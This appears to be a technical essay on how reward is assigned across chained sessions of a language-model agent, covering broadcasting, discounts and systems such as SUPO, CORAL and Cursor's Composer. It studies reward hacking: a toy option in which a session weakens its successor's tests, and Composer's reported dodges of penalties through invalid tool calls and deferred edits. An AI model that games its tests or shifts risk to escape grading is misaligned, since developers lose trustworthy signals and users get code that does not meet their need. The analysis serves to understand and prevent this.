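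*QED-Nano* (2026), which applies the method to mathematical proofs, separates the two roles further. A frozen copy of another model writes the summaries during training, for speed, and the trained model writes its own at test time. The trained model's summaries may still change as a side effect of its other training, but training never scores them.

### Why mixed handoffs add noise but no credit

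Sampling all eight attempts from the same summary also makes the comparison between them fairer. GRPO, the training algorithm here, compares each attempt with its group's average. If the attempts started from different summaries, that comparison would partly measure what each one inherited.

Suppose a trainer groups successors that inherit from FINISH, DOCUMENT and LOWER THE BAR in equal numbers, and their chances of passing are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. The variance of the reward across all of them is 0.24. Luck and the successors' own choices account for 0.18 of this. Differences between handoffs account for the other 0.06, so a quarter of the variance has nothing to do with what the successors did. A mediocre successor that inherits weakened tests will often get a positive advantage, and a careful one that inherits no notes will often get a negative one.

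Information about the handoffs does enter training, but the update applies it to the successor's tokens. There, the effect of the inherited state averages out, as a baseline's would, and only makes the gradient noisier. (Dividing by the group's standard deviation complicates the averaging slightly.) The update doesn't include session 1's tokens. To credit session 1 for its handoff, the trainer would have to average the results of each handoff's successors and apply that average to session 1's tokens, as Wu and colleagues did in their trial with summaries.

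### MEMCON, where maintenance helps later tasks

A similar gap appears in systems that carry memory from one task to another. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MEMCON, a small controller that decides when an agent should retrieve memories, reuse a stored plan, consolidate its memory store or delete from it. The language model stays frozen. The controller keeps a table of estimated values, one for each combination of situation and memory operation, and updates it after every task.

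If a task involves $n$ memory decisions and ends with reward $r$, the update for decision $j$, counting from zero, is

$$Q(\phi_j, a_j) \leftarrow Q(\phi_j, a_j) + \alpha\left[\gamma^{\,n-j-1}\, r - Q(\phi_j, a_j)\right],$$

where $\phi_j$ describes the situation, $a_j$ is the operation, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. The last decision before the result gets full credit and earlier ones get less. The reward $r$ belongs to the current task alone, and nothing in the formula refers to the next task.

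Jiang and colleagues note that maintenance may help later tasks without receiving credit for it. Consolidating memory resembles DOCUMENT in this respect, because it takes effort now and much of its benefit comes later. MEMCON still raised average success across six benchmarks by 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points over the memory system it was built on, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. Much of what the controller decides, such as how many memories to retrieve, benefits the current task. The figures do not show how much more MEMCON would gain if consolidation received credit for later tasks.

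### The 2020 test of whether credit stays inside an episode

Leaving the later reward out of the formula does not guarantee that a learner will ignore the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built the first published tests of this. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own later inputs, such as the change a session makes to its successor's inputs through the handoff. They call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learner behaves as if it did not. Per-session grading is meant to hide the incentive to shape the successor, but the incentive remains because session 1 can still raise the later score.

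In their main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The reward in each round depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the reward in the current round and subtracts a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The agent cannot see its previous move. Its policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting.

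Krueger and colleagues trained this policy with REINFORCE and a discount factor of zero, so each action received credit only for its own round. By the table, an agent that cooperates with probability $q$ earns a long-run average reward of $(q-1)/2$. The full gradient therefore favours cooperation with a slope of +1/2, which is the sum of −1/2 from the current round and +1 from the next. Setting the discount to zero leaves only the −1/2, so the agent should learn to defect. In experiments, the plain algorithm almost never learned to cooperate. Defecting counts as a pass because the test checks whether a learner that is supposed to ignore the future does so.

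A second test uses supervised learning. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for each is best for the current round. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first easier to predict in the next round. Ordinary gradient descent passed this test as well.

#### Why Q-learning sometimes cooperates

With the discount factor at zero, Q-learning's running estimates of each action's value also include only the current round's reward. If the agent were equally likely to have cooperated or defected in the previous round, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so the agent would defect.

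But an agent usually repeats its previous move, so that move is not random. Repeated cooperation earns 0 each time, and repeated defection earns −1/2. The estimates therefore mix up the value of an action with the value of being an agent that habitually takes it. In some runs this produced a lasting cycle. The agent mostly cooperates and occasionally tries defecting, which earns 1/2 and raises the estimate for defection. Once that estimate is higher, the agent switches to defecting, earns −1/2 for each repeated defection, and soon goes back to cooperating. The two estimates stayed close to each other, at about −0.07.

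Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting after defecting, and set its first inherited move to cooperation. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent then ended up mostly cooperating, typically 80% to 90% of the time, and the pattern persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 rounds. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect.

Policy gradients avoid this problem because they compare actions drawn from the current policy, whose choice in this test is independent of the previous move. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy gradients, so the Q-learning failure mainly matters for other designs. MEMCON is closer to Q-learning, since it also keeps running averages of what followed each operation. If a controller consolidated habitually, good results would tend to follow consolidation, partly because earlier consolidation had improved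 the memory. Maintenance could then get some accidental credit, but the effect was too delicate in the 2020 test to rely on.

#### What population-based training does

Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and periodically compares them. After each interval, the worst 20% receive copies of the weights and settings of the best 20%, and then all the learners' settings change slightly at random. Krueger and colleagues added this outer loop to the same short-sighted REINFORCE learners. Many populations then learned to cooperate, especially large ones with short intervals between comparisons. The outer loop led to the same failure in the supervised test.

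Cooperation spread even though the comparison used only the reward in the last round of each interval. This happened even when the interval was a single round, so the outer loop cannot have been adding up rewards over time. It responded to the same correlation that misled Q-learning. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current reward includes the benefit of that cooperation.

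For example, suppose five agents all cooperate and earn 0, until one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, and the outer loop copies it over another agent. In the next round, the original defector earns −1/2. The new defector earns 1/2, because its environment still carries the cooperation of the agent it replaced. In the round after that, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop starts copying cooperators over defectors.

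In a control experiment that isolated the more obvious mechanism, Krueger and colleagues replaced the population with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised total reward over the last $T$ rounds. Cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1. The inner learner still optimised for immediate reward, but the outer loop then optimised across rounds, and its effect outweighed the inner learner's often enough to change the behaviour.

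#### Where context swapping works and where it fails

The proposed fix, *context swapping*, moves learners between copies of the environment. With $N$ learners and $N$ copies, learner $i$ spends round $t$ in copy $(i+t) \bmod N$. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner in that copy, which is a competitor, so the outer loop stops favouring cooperation.

In the two simple tests, this brought cooperation down to nearly the level of the plain algorithm, except in a population of ten agents compared after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. None of the Q-learning runs ended up mostly cooperating.

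Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation. Krueger and colleagues modelled a news recommender whose choices change what users are interested in and whether they come back. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and by a larger amount, even with context swapping. A plausible reason is that all the recommenders push users in similar directions, so a recommender that moves to another copy of the simulation finds users whom the others have already made easier to predict.

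Chained coding agents raise a similar problem. Sessions of one model share their weights, so swapping repositories among them only passes the benefit of a good handoff to another session of the same model. Swapping can still help developers compare different models or checkpoints. If every candidate continues from the same repositories and notes, written by a model outside the comparison, no candidate gains from its own handoffs.

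#### The proposal to test language models

A later forum post, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, proposes using the prisoner's dilemma to test whether language models are consequence-blind, meaning that they do not act on incentives to influence their environment. The post reports no results. It notes a basic difficulty: the 2020 test evaluates learning algorithms, but a pretrained model is already the product of one, so someone has to tell the model its goal. A prompt could do this, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. The post favors fine-tuning the model in the test environment with rewards that cover only the current round, and would treat persistent cooperation as fairly strong evidence of a malign system.

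That reading seems too strong. A commenter points out that a model might cooperate because it is imitating the far-sighted people in its training data. The reply suggests moving the test far from that data, perhaps with an invented language. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) offers a more speculative explanation. A model that had absorbed functional decision theory, which encourages agents to cooperate with others that reason as they do, might give up performance on one example to make later ones more predictable. Cooperation in the test would not distinguish between these explanations. It would be hard to attribute to the training reward only if it persisted after fine-tuning meant to remove it.

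### Routes by which later results return

For language-model agents, the more practical worry is that developers often use several training and selection steps, only some of which grade sessions separately. At least three common practices can let a later session's result affect how an earlier session's behavior is trained or selected.

#### Fine-tuning on successful chains

Suppose developers sample many chains, keep those whose final result is good, and fine-tune the model to imitate everything in them. Even without an explicit reward function, this is REINFORCE with a chain reward and no baseline, because session 1's tokens get a weight of 1 if the chain succeeded and 0 if it failed. The gradient therefore includes the cross-session term again.

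In the three-option example, a filter that keeps every chain whose successor passed its check quickly shifts the model toward LOWER THE BAR. The model starts by choosing each option a third of the time, and the filter keeps 30% of FINISH chains, 60% of DOCUMENT chains and 90% of LOWER THE BAR chains. If the model then learns to match the surviving data exactly, it will choose FINISH 17% of the time, DOCUMENT 33% and LOWER THE BAR 50%. A second round raises LOWER THE BAR to 64%. The filter teaches the model to weaken tests even if all the reinforcement learning before and after it uses per-session grading.

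Developers can avoid this by filtering each session's transcript on that session's own result. The proportions would then be 36%, 32% and 32%, which matches the direction of the per-session update. Like that update, this filtering has the drawback of discouraging documentation.

#### Choosing checkpoints by chain performance

Keeping the checkpoint that does best on multi-session tasks is a small outer loop, like Carlsmith's selection among StarCraft agents. The population-based experiments show that such a loop can overturn what the inner training teaches. They also suggest that it has to be strong to do so, since cooperation depended on large populations and frequent comparisons. A single choice among eight checkpoints provides at most three bits of information, far too little to build a complicated strategy from nothing. It can still select between habits the checkpoints already have,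 such as writing long or short notes.

The pressure grows when developers make this choice repeatedly. If they test every new version on the same multi-session benchmark, continue from the one that scores best and do this hundreds of times, their process is much closer to the 2020 set-up.

#### Feedback from production

Some rewards arrive after the session because they come from users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. The company serves the model, collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs evaluations to check the new version for regressions, and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

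In a live comparison, the method raised the rate at which the agent's edits persisted in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Both measures depend on what happens after the agent stops. An edit persists only if no person or later agent session removes it. Jackson and colleagues report persistence as an outcome and do not list it as a component of the reward. If a developer did reward it, session 1 would receive credit for its successor's decision to leave the code alone. Good code tends to persist, but so does code that a later session treats as too risky to change or has been told not to change.

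Composer also learned to move risk outside the graded part of its work. At first, the training system discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor fixed this by changing the reward function after monitoring showed that the model was editing less and less.

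The second behaviour has a counterpart in a chain. A session graded only on the code it wrote can leave the difficult part to its successor and lose nothing when the successor fails. Per-session grading therefore requires a clear statement of what each session was supposed to finish. Otherwise, the easiest way to score well will be to leave the hard work to the next session.

Jackson and colleagues expect the delay before feedback to grow. Users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but agents that work in the background may hear from them only every few hours or less often. Users will then judge a complete outcome, possibly the work of several sessions, which makes the feedback clearer about the result but harder to trace to a particular session. The delay also works against the five-hour cycle, which exists partly to keep the model in training nearly the same as the one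 that generated the data. When a user responds to a day's work, Cursor may have already replaced the model several times since the first session.

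## Giving every session the reward of the whole chain

Per-session grading gives session 1 no credit for how well its successor does. The simplest way to restore that credit is broadcasting, which applies the chain's final result to every token in the chain. Researchers at ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have published versions of it, and Cursor uses it to train Composer.

### How broadcasting works

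The trainer samples a group of complete chains from one starting prompt, and a grader scores the final result of each. The trainer then applies each chain's GRPO advantage to every token the model wrote in that chain.

A summary enters this process twice. In session 1's record, it is the model's output, so the update makes it more or less likely. In the successor's record, it is part of the prompt, where it affects what the successor writes, but the update does not act on it directly.

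Suppose a trainer samples four chains of the three-option example and gives each chain a reward of 1 if the successor passes its check and 0 if it fails. In one chain, session 1 makes the check easier to pass, and the successor passes. In two others, session 1 documents its work, and one successor passes while the other fails. In the last, session 1 only finishes its own part, and the successor fails. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the passing chains get an advantage of +1 and the failing chains get −1. Training therefore makes one set of careful notes more likely and another, perhaps equally good, less likely.

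Averaging over many chains fixes this, but slowly. When successors started from a mixture of the three handoffs, a quarter of the variance in their rewards came from the handoffs. That quarter, which was noise for training the successor, is the signal for training session 1, and the other three quarters are noise.

Long chains are likely to be much worse. If good notes in one session out of ten raise the chance of final success from 50% to 55%, it takes about 800 chains with the notes and 800 without before the difference is twice its standard error. At Zhang's figure of 100,000 to 500,000 tokens per rollout, those 1,600 chains would use 160 to 800 million tokens. Training updates contain the same noise, even though the trainer never runs this test explicitly.

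### The three options under chain reward

For three versions of the chain reward, the table shows each option's value and the push on its score when the options are equally likely, before multiplying by the step size.

| Option | Both checks added | Push | Final check only | Push | Own check plus user's real need | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINISH | 1.1 | −0.078 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 1.1 | −0.011 |
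| DOCUMENT | 1.3 | −0.011 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.3 | +0.056 |
| LOWER THE BAR | 1.6 | +0.089 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 1.0 | −0.044 |

Adding the two checks and using only the final check both favour LOWER THE BAR, because weakening the tests earns more reward than documenting does. Chain reward still encourages documentation. If session 1 could not edit the tests and had to choose between FINISH and DOCUMENT, the summed reward would push DOCUMENT up by 0.05 and FINISH down by 0.05, reversing the preference that per-session grading produces.

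With the summed reward and a step size of 0.1, LOWER THE BAR reaches 90% probability after about 290 average updates, while FINISH needed about 1,080 under per-session grading. By then the successor passes its check 86% of the time, up from 60%, but its work meets the user's real need only 32% of the time, down from 40%. The user ends up about as badly off as under per-session grading, where the successor's pass rate also fell and a developer could have noticed the problem. Under chain reward the pass rate rises, so training looks successful to a developer who watches that rate.

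In the last two columns, where the grader judges the successor by the user's real need, only DOCUMENT again gets a positive push. Broadcasting makes session 1's reward depend on the final result, so the quality of the final grade matters more than it did when each session was rewarded only for its own work.

Adding the checks makes the gradient slightly noisier than using the final one alone, because it brings back the term that pairs the successor's tokens with session 1's reward. That term averages to zero.

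### A gradient that splits at each summary

*Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) derives the gradient for a chain with any number of summaries. In the paper's method, SUPO, the agent works until its context passes a set length. The harness then adds an instruction to summarise, and the next context contains only the original prompt and the new summary.

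Let $x$ be the original prompt, $y_k$ everything the agent writes in session $k$ before its summary, and $m_k$ the summary. Leaving the tool outputs out of the notation, the gradient for a chain of $K$ sessions with final reward $R$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, m_{k-1}) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m_k \mid x, m_{k-1}, y_k)\Big)\right],$$

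where $m_0$ is empty and the last session ends with an answer instead of a summary, so it has no $m_K$ term.

The $y_k$ terms train the agent's work within each session, and the $m_k$ terms train its summaries. Every term is multiplied by $R$, so the summary that ends session 1 gets credit for an answer the agent may write many sessions later. This extends the earlier two-session derivation to $K$ sessions, with every reward except the last equal to zero.

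The resets contribute nothing to the gradient, because a fixed rule builds each new context from the prompt and the summary. The gradient is therefore a sum of ordinary single-context gradients. Software that already trains agents in one context can process each session as a separate example and needs only the shared reward added. Cassano and Rush likewise say that Cursor's version did not require significant changes to training. This ease of implementation is probably one reason that broadcasting is so common.

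### Who writes the handoff, and whether training reaches it

Cursor's Composer model writes its own summaries. When its context reaches a fixed length, the harness inserts a request for a summary. The model gets some space to think before writing it, then continues from the summary and some stored state, such as its plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries. Cursor applies the final reward to every token the model produced in the chain. Cassano and Rush say this strengthens the summaries that made good rollouts work and weakens those that lost critical information. Cursor announced the technique in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026), and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) describes the same reward scheme for the next model.

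Zhu and colleagues trained an agent called CORAL, which saves its plan and verified facts piece by piece through tool calls. Those calls are part of the session's output, so the chain's reward applies to them as well as to the searches around them.

In *ReSum*, by contrast, a separate model, ReSumTool-30B, writes the summaries. Its developers had already fine-tuned it on more than 9,000 pairs of conversations and summaries built with a larger model. During reinforcement learning, each summary is part of the next session's input, so the update does not train the model that wrote it. Two later papers on context management, *ContextPilot* (2026) and *ACM* (2026), also describe the ReSum summariser as external. *ContextPilot* trains its copy of SUPO, however, on the summaries that the policy writes. *ECHO* (2026) treats SUPO-style summaries as its closest baseline because the policy learns to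 write the text that manages its own context.

Session 1 still has influence and gets credit in ReSum, because its searches determine what material the summariser receives. In the notation above, the $m_k$ terms disappear but the $y_k$ terms still carry the final reward. The agent learns to gather material that leads to useful summaries and to continue from them, but it does not learn to write them.

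An external summariser limits session 1's ability to shape its successor but cannot eliminate it. Session 1 can put a misleading claim in its reasoning, and the summariser may repeat it. On a coding task, session 1 could also edit files that the successor opens directly.

### How much the training improves results

Cassano and Rush compared Composer's summaries with those from a carefully tuned prompting method. That method's prompt is thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and its summaries average more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt contains little more than a request to summarise the conversation, and its summaries average about 1,000 tokens. On hard tasks from Cursor's internal benchmark, with summaries triggered at either 40,000 or 80,000 tokens, Composer's method halved the error from compaction.

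This is good evidence that the training method as a whole works, but it does not isolate the effect of giving summaries credit. Training taught Composer both to write short summaries and to continue from them. To separate these effects, Cursor would have to train a second model in the same way but leave the summary tokens out of the update. Cassano and Rush report no such ablation. It is not obvious that crediting summaries helps, since Wu and colleagues got worse results when they rewarded summaries in their preliminary trial.

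Lu and colleagues republished their work in July 2026 as *Beyond the Context Window*. Their poster for it compares SUPO with ordinary single-context GRPO on SWE-bench Verified, CodeGym (a synthetic test of repeated function calling) and BrowseComp-Plus (a difficult search benchmark). SUPO's total context is its window size multiplied by the maximum number of sessions.

| Benchmark | GRPO | SUPO | Total context, GRPO | Total context, SUPO |
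|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGym | 44.5% | 47.7% | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 39.0% | 53.0% | 64,000 | 192,000 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 48.0% | 55.0% | 32,000 | 320,000 |

SUPO's large gains come where it could also read and write far more text in total than GRPO. On SWE-bench Verified, it made 74.9 tool calls per task, compared with 27.8 for GRPO. The fairest comparison in the table is CodeGym, where both methods had the same limit on total text and SUPO gained 3.2 points. That result is still useful because SUPO achieved it with a context window of only 4,000 tokens.

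Some of the advantage of using summaries existed before training. The untrained model scored 31.0% on BrowseComp-Plus with summaries and 28.0% without them. Training then added 22 points with summaries and 11 without. The 11-point difference between these gains could come from better summaries, better use of them, or the longer rollouts that summaries make possible.

SUPO's summaries kept working in longer chains than those used in training. When Lu and colleagues allowed more rounds of summarising at test time, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 53% to 60%. A developer can therefore train on short chains and deploy on longer ones, at least for search. But any habits that training instils in handoffs, including harmful ones, could also carry over to longer chains.

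ReSum includes a more informative comparison, although it does not test summary writing. It trained agents of three sizes with ordinary GRPO in a single context, then gave them the external summariser only at test time. Adding the summariser raised accuracy by 4.4 points, averaged over the three sizes and three benchmarks. Agents trained on summarised chains with broadcasting scored a further 2.4 points higher on average, but one of the nine comparisons was a tie and one slightly favoured the agent trained in a single context. Most of the improvement over a plain GRPO agent therefore came from having summaries. The further 2.4 points include the benefit of practising with summaries and any benefit from crediting early sessions with the final result.

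### Why CORAL says little about credit across resets

Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on example trajectories, then trained it with broadcasting. They tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require an agent to search the web and reason over several steps, and ran each of the 103 questions eight times.

| GAIA questions | After fine-tuning | After broadcasting |
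|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (39 questions) | 47.1% | 46.2% |
| Level 2 (52 questions) | 43.5% | 45.7% |
| Level 3 (12 questions) | 15.6% | 19.8% |
| All | 41.6% | 42.8% |

The gains are larger on the harder levels, where handoffs should matter most. But the overall gain of 1.2 points is smaller than its standard error of about 1.4, based on eight runs of each model, with a standard deviation between runs of 3.5 points before reinforcement learning and 1.9 after. At Level 3, where one question is worth 8.3 points, the gain of 4.2 points is also smaller than its standard error of about 4.8. These standard errors cover only repeated runs of the two models on the same questions, not variation between training runs. Zhu and colleagues themselves describe the Level 3 scores as directional evidence.

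Broadcasting may have made the agent more consistent without giving it new abilities. The worst of the eight runs improved from 36.9% to 39.8%, but the share of questions that at least one run answered correctly fell from 71.8% to 68.9%. In contrast, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows both average performance and the best result from several attempts improving during training.

A more basic problem is that CORAL's trained agent rarely resets its context. It averages 0.21 resets per task on GAIA, the same as before reinforcement learning, so at least 79% of its runs stay within one session. For better handoffs to explain the whole 1.2-point gain, accuracy on runs with a reset would have to rise by at least 5.7 points. It is at least as likely that broadcasting improved work within a session, where it amounts to standard reinforcement learning. The paper's ablations vary the fine-tuning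 data but not the reward scheme, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

CORAL does provide clear evidence that saved notes influence the successor. Zhu and colleagues altered entries in the notes during runs that would otherwise have succeeded. When they changed a fact a few steps after the agent had confirmed it, the agent often noticed, because the search results behind it were still in context. When they changed a fact saved before a reset, the agent never recovered. This was a qualitative check with no error rates, but the result fits how resets work. The successor has the claim without the evidence for it, so it has little reason to doubt a false statement unless it repeats the research.

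### Chains of unequal length

Chains in the same group can have different numbers of sessions, which raises the question of what to average over. CORAL gives session $j$ of chain $i$ the whole chain's reward, $R_i^j = R_i$, and then computes

$$\hat{A}_i^j = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(\mathcal{R})}{\text{std}(\mathcal{R})},$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ contains the reward of each chain once for every session in it. A five-session chain therefore counts five times in the mean.

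The advantages enter an objective that averages over all the tokens in the group:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} |e_i^j|} \sum_{i,j,t} \min\left(\rho_{i,j,t}\,\hat{A}_i^j,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,j,t},\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i^j\right)\right].$$

Here $|e_i^j|$ is the length of a session and $\rho_{i,j,t}$ is token $t$'s new probability divided by its old one. Clipping removes the incentive to make a well-rewarded token more than 28% more likely, or a badly rewarded one more than 20% less likely, before the trainer collects fresh data.

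Suppose that, of four chains, one succeeds after five sessions, one succeeds after a single session, and two fail after a single session each. Counting each chain once gives a mean reward of 0.5 and advantages of +1 for success and −1 for failure. Counting each session once gives eight entries, six of which are successes, so the mean rises to 0.75 and the advantages become +0.58 for success and −1.73 for failure.

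The general rule resembles Han and Hu's result about the group mean. If a chain has $n_i$ of the group's $N$ sessions, its reward minus the pooled mean equals

$$\left(1 - \frac{n_i}{N}\right)\left(R_i - \text{mean of the other chains' sessions}\right).$$

The factor is 3/8 for the five-session chain and 7/8 for each of the others. Long chains supply more tokens to the update, but each token has a smaller advantage, which is strange for a method meant to train agents on long tasks.

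SUPO counts each chain once when normalising rewards. Lu and colleagues also tested normalising over the separate parts of each chain, which appears to be what CORAL does, and say this dilutes the credit for long successful chains. It reduced accuracy from 53.0% to 49.0% on BrowseComp-Plus and from 47.7% to 42.1% on CodeGym, where it did worse than ordinary GRPO. If CORAL's agent reset as rarely in training as it did on GAIA, the choice probably made little difference to CORAL's results.

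SUPO excludes a chain from the update if it reaches the limit on steps or summaries without answering, although its reward still counts in the group's mean. Without this exclusion, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell to 44.0%, and Lu and colleagues report that the agent's pattern of summarising collapsed. A likely explanation is that chains with many summaries reach the limit more often. If these chains count as failures, broadcasting gives all their summaries a negative advantage, including the good ones, and the agent learns to summarise less.

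The exclusion could in principle let an agent that expects to fail escape the penalty by never finishing, much as Composer once avoided penalties by making invalid tool calls. Session 1 could help by leaving its successor more checks than it can finish. Lu and colleagues report no such behavior. Cursor tried masking overlong rollouts at small scale, saw no benefit and left them unmasked.

### What the final reward counts

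A single final reward can combine several measurements, and broadcasting applies all of them to every session. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Composer's reward depends on correctness, succinctness and good engineering practice. Cursor adds rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for behaviour such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. It also applies a length penalty,

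$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)},$$

where $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve and $x$ combines the rollout's tokens, tool calls and turns. The curve flattens as $x$ grows, so an extra tool call costs more on a short task than on a long one.

These terms give a session new ways to earn reward by shaping its successor. If $x$ covers the whole chain, as the word "rollout" suggests, session 1 gets credit for notes that save its successor twenty tool calls, even when the final code is no better. It would get the same credit for a note that persuades the successor to skip twenty useful tests, provided the grader doesn't catch the consequences. The penalty for unfinished items encourages a session to finish its list or pass it on clearly, but also to write a shorter list.

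During training, Cursor noticed Composer leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. Comments stay in the repository after a context reset, so they could serve as an extra handoff. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* does not attribute the behaviour to this use, and it could have arisen for other reasons, such as reducing the amount of text that counts as thinking. Cursor mentions it as an example of the unexpected behaviour for which it occasionally adds new rewards.

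Cursor also chose not to divide advantages by the standard deviation. When every rollout in a group is equally correct, their rewards differ only slightly, because of style or length. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation would give these differences as much weight as the difference between success and failure. In a chain, this would amplify accidental features of a handoff, such as its wording, whenever they coincided with a slightly shorter run.

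One of Composer's summaries shows how closely information and changes to the environment can be mixed. The task was to compile the game Doom to run on an emulator, a user-supplied program that imitates another computer. An early research checkpoint solved it in 170 turns. The published summary condenses more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. In it, Composer records that it rewrote the emulator's memory system because the original ran out of memory. The new version returns zero when a program reads outside valid memory, which Composer warns can hide bugs. Composer also lists unfinished work for "the next assistant".

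The session had changed the program that would run its successor's work in a way that could make a faulty result appear to run correctly, even though this handoff looks good. Broadcasting gives the edit and the honest warning about it the same advantage. If the edit alone is enough to raise the final score, training provides little incentive to preserve the warning. The reference to another assistant is also weak evidence of the model's intent, since a model could learn that phrasing from ordinary handover notes.

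The experiments with SUPO, ReSum and CORAL mostly avoid this problem. Their graders check the final answer against a reference or run tests that the benchmark keeps outside the agent's rollout, so session 1 gains nothing by weakening the checks it can reach. These experiments match the version of the three-option example in which the grader measures the user's real need. Their results support using chain reward with such a grader, but don't show what the same method teaches when a session can edit the tests that decide its reward.

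### What developers have disclosed

Cursor's account of Composer is unusually specific for a commercial model, but it omits some details. Cassano and Rush say that Composer often summarises several times on hard examples, without giving the share of training rollouts that contain a summary. CORAL shows that this share determines how much of the training concerns handoffs. Cassano and Rush also do not say whether Composer can edit the tests that produce its reward.

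According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor's system can update the model's weights in the middle of a rollout, so a later session may run on slightly newer weights than the one that wrote its summary. This makes the chain less uniform than the theory assumes. Composer 2 also starts from Kimi K2.5, a model made by Moonshot, so some of Composer 2's habits in writing and reading summaries may come from training that Cursor did not design.

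The evidence on ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent comes from research papers, which give equations and ablations for experiments on particular models. The papers don't show that the companies train their commercial agents the same way.

OpenAI describes GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max as natively trained across multiple context windows, which fits several of the schemes discussed so far. OpenAI could have given every session the chain's final reward, trained the model to continue from summaries that received no credit, or fine-tuned it on successful chains. Sharing the final reward and fine-tuning on successful chains would both reward early sessions for later results, while training only the continuation would not. Anthropic's posts on harness design explain how a finished model passes work between sessions when people use it, not how it was trained.

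## Discounts and improvement rewards between sessions

A discount between sessions covers the range between per-session grading and chain reward. Session 1's return becomes

$$G_1 = R_1 + \gamma R_2,$$

where $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1. In a longer chain, the reward of a session $d$ places later counts for $\gamma^d$ of its value. A discount of 0 is per-session grading, and a discount of 1 is chain reward with the sessions' rewards added together. Values in between also make the update less noisy, because luck in the successor's result enters session 1's return multiplied by $\gamma$.

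The discount compounds quickly. At 0.6, the first of ten sessions gets credit for about 1% of a reward that arrives in the tenth.

### What a small discount favours

In the three-option example, session 1's average return depends on the discount as follows.

| Discount | FINISH | DOCUMENT | LOWER THE BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.85 | 0.925 |
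| 0.6 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.60 |

Compared with FINISH, DOCUMENT lowers session 1's own pass rate by 0.1 and raises its successor's by 0.3, so it scores higher than FINISH when $0.3\gamma > 0.1$, or at discounts above 1/3. LOWER THE BAR also lowers session 1's pass rate by 0.1 but raises the successor's by 0.6, so it scores higher than FINISH at discounts above 1/6 and higher than DOCUMENT at every discount above zero.

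A small discount is therefore a poor compromise here, because a developer who raises it from zero to get better notes will get weakened tests first. Below 1/6, FINISH has the highest return, so training favours the same behaviour as per-session grading and the developer gains nothing from the discount. Between 1/6 and 1/3, training favours weakening the tests over FINISH, and FINISH over documentation.

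In general, an option that lowers session 1's own reward by $c$ and raises its successor's by $g$ beats FINISH when the discount exceeds $c/g$. Shortcuts can have a low threshold because one edit to a test can almost guarantee that the successor passes, while good notes only help a successor that still has to do the work. If the edit doesn't lower session 1's own reward, any discount above zero favours it. Thresholds are also lower in longer chains when an effect lasts, because session 1 then receives $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ times the gain.

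If the grader judges the successor by the user's real need, LOWER THE BAR returns $0.7 + 0.3\gamma$ and FINISH returns $0.8 + 0.3\gamma$, so weakening the tests always returns less than FINISH. The threshold for DOCUMENT stays at 1/3. Developers with a sound grader can choose the discount based on how well the model learns, but no discount makes DOCUMENT the best option when the grader is weak.

### LaMer's three attempts

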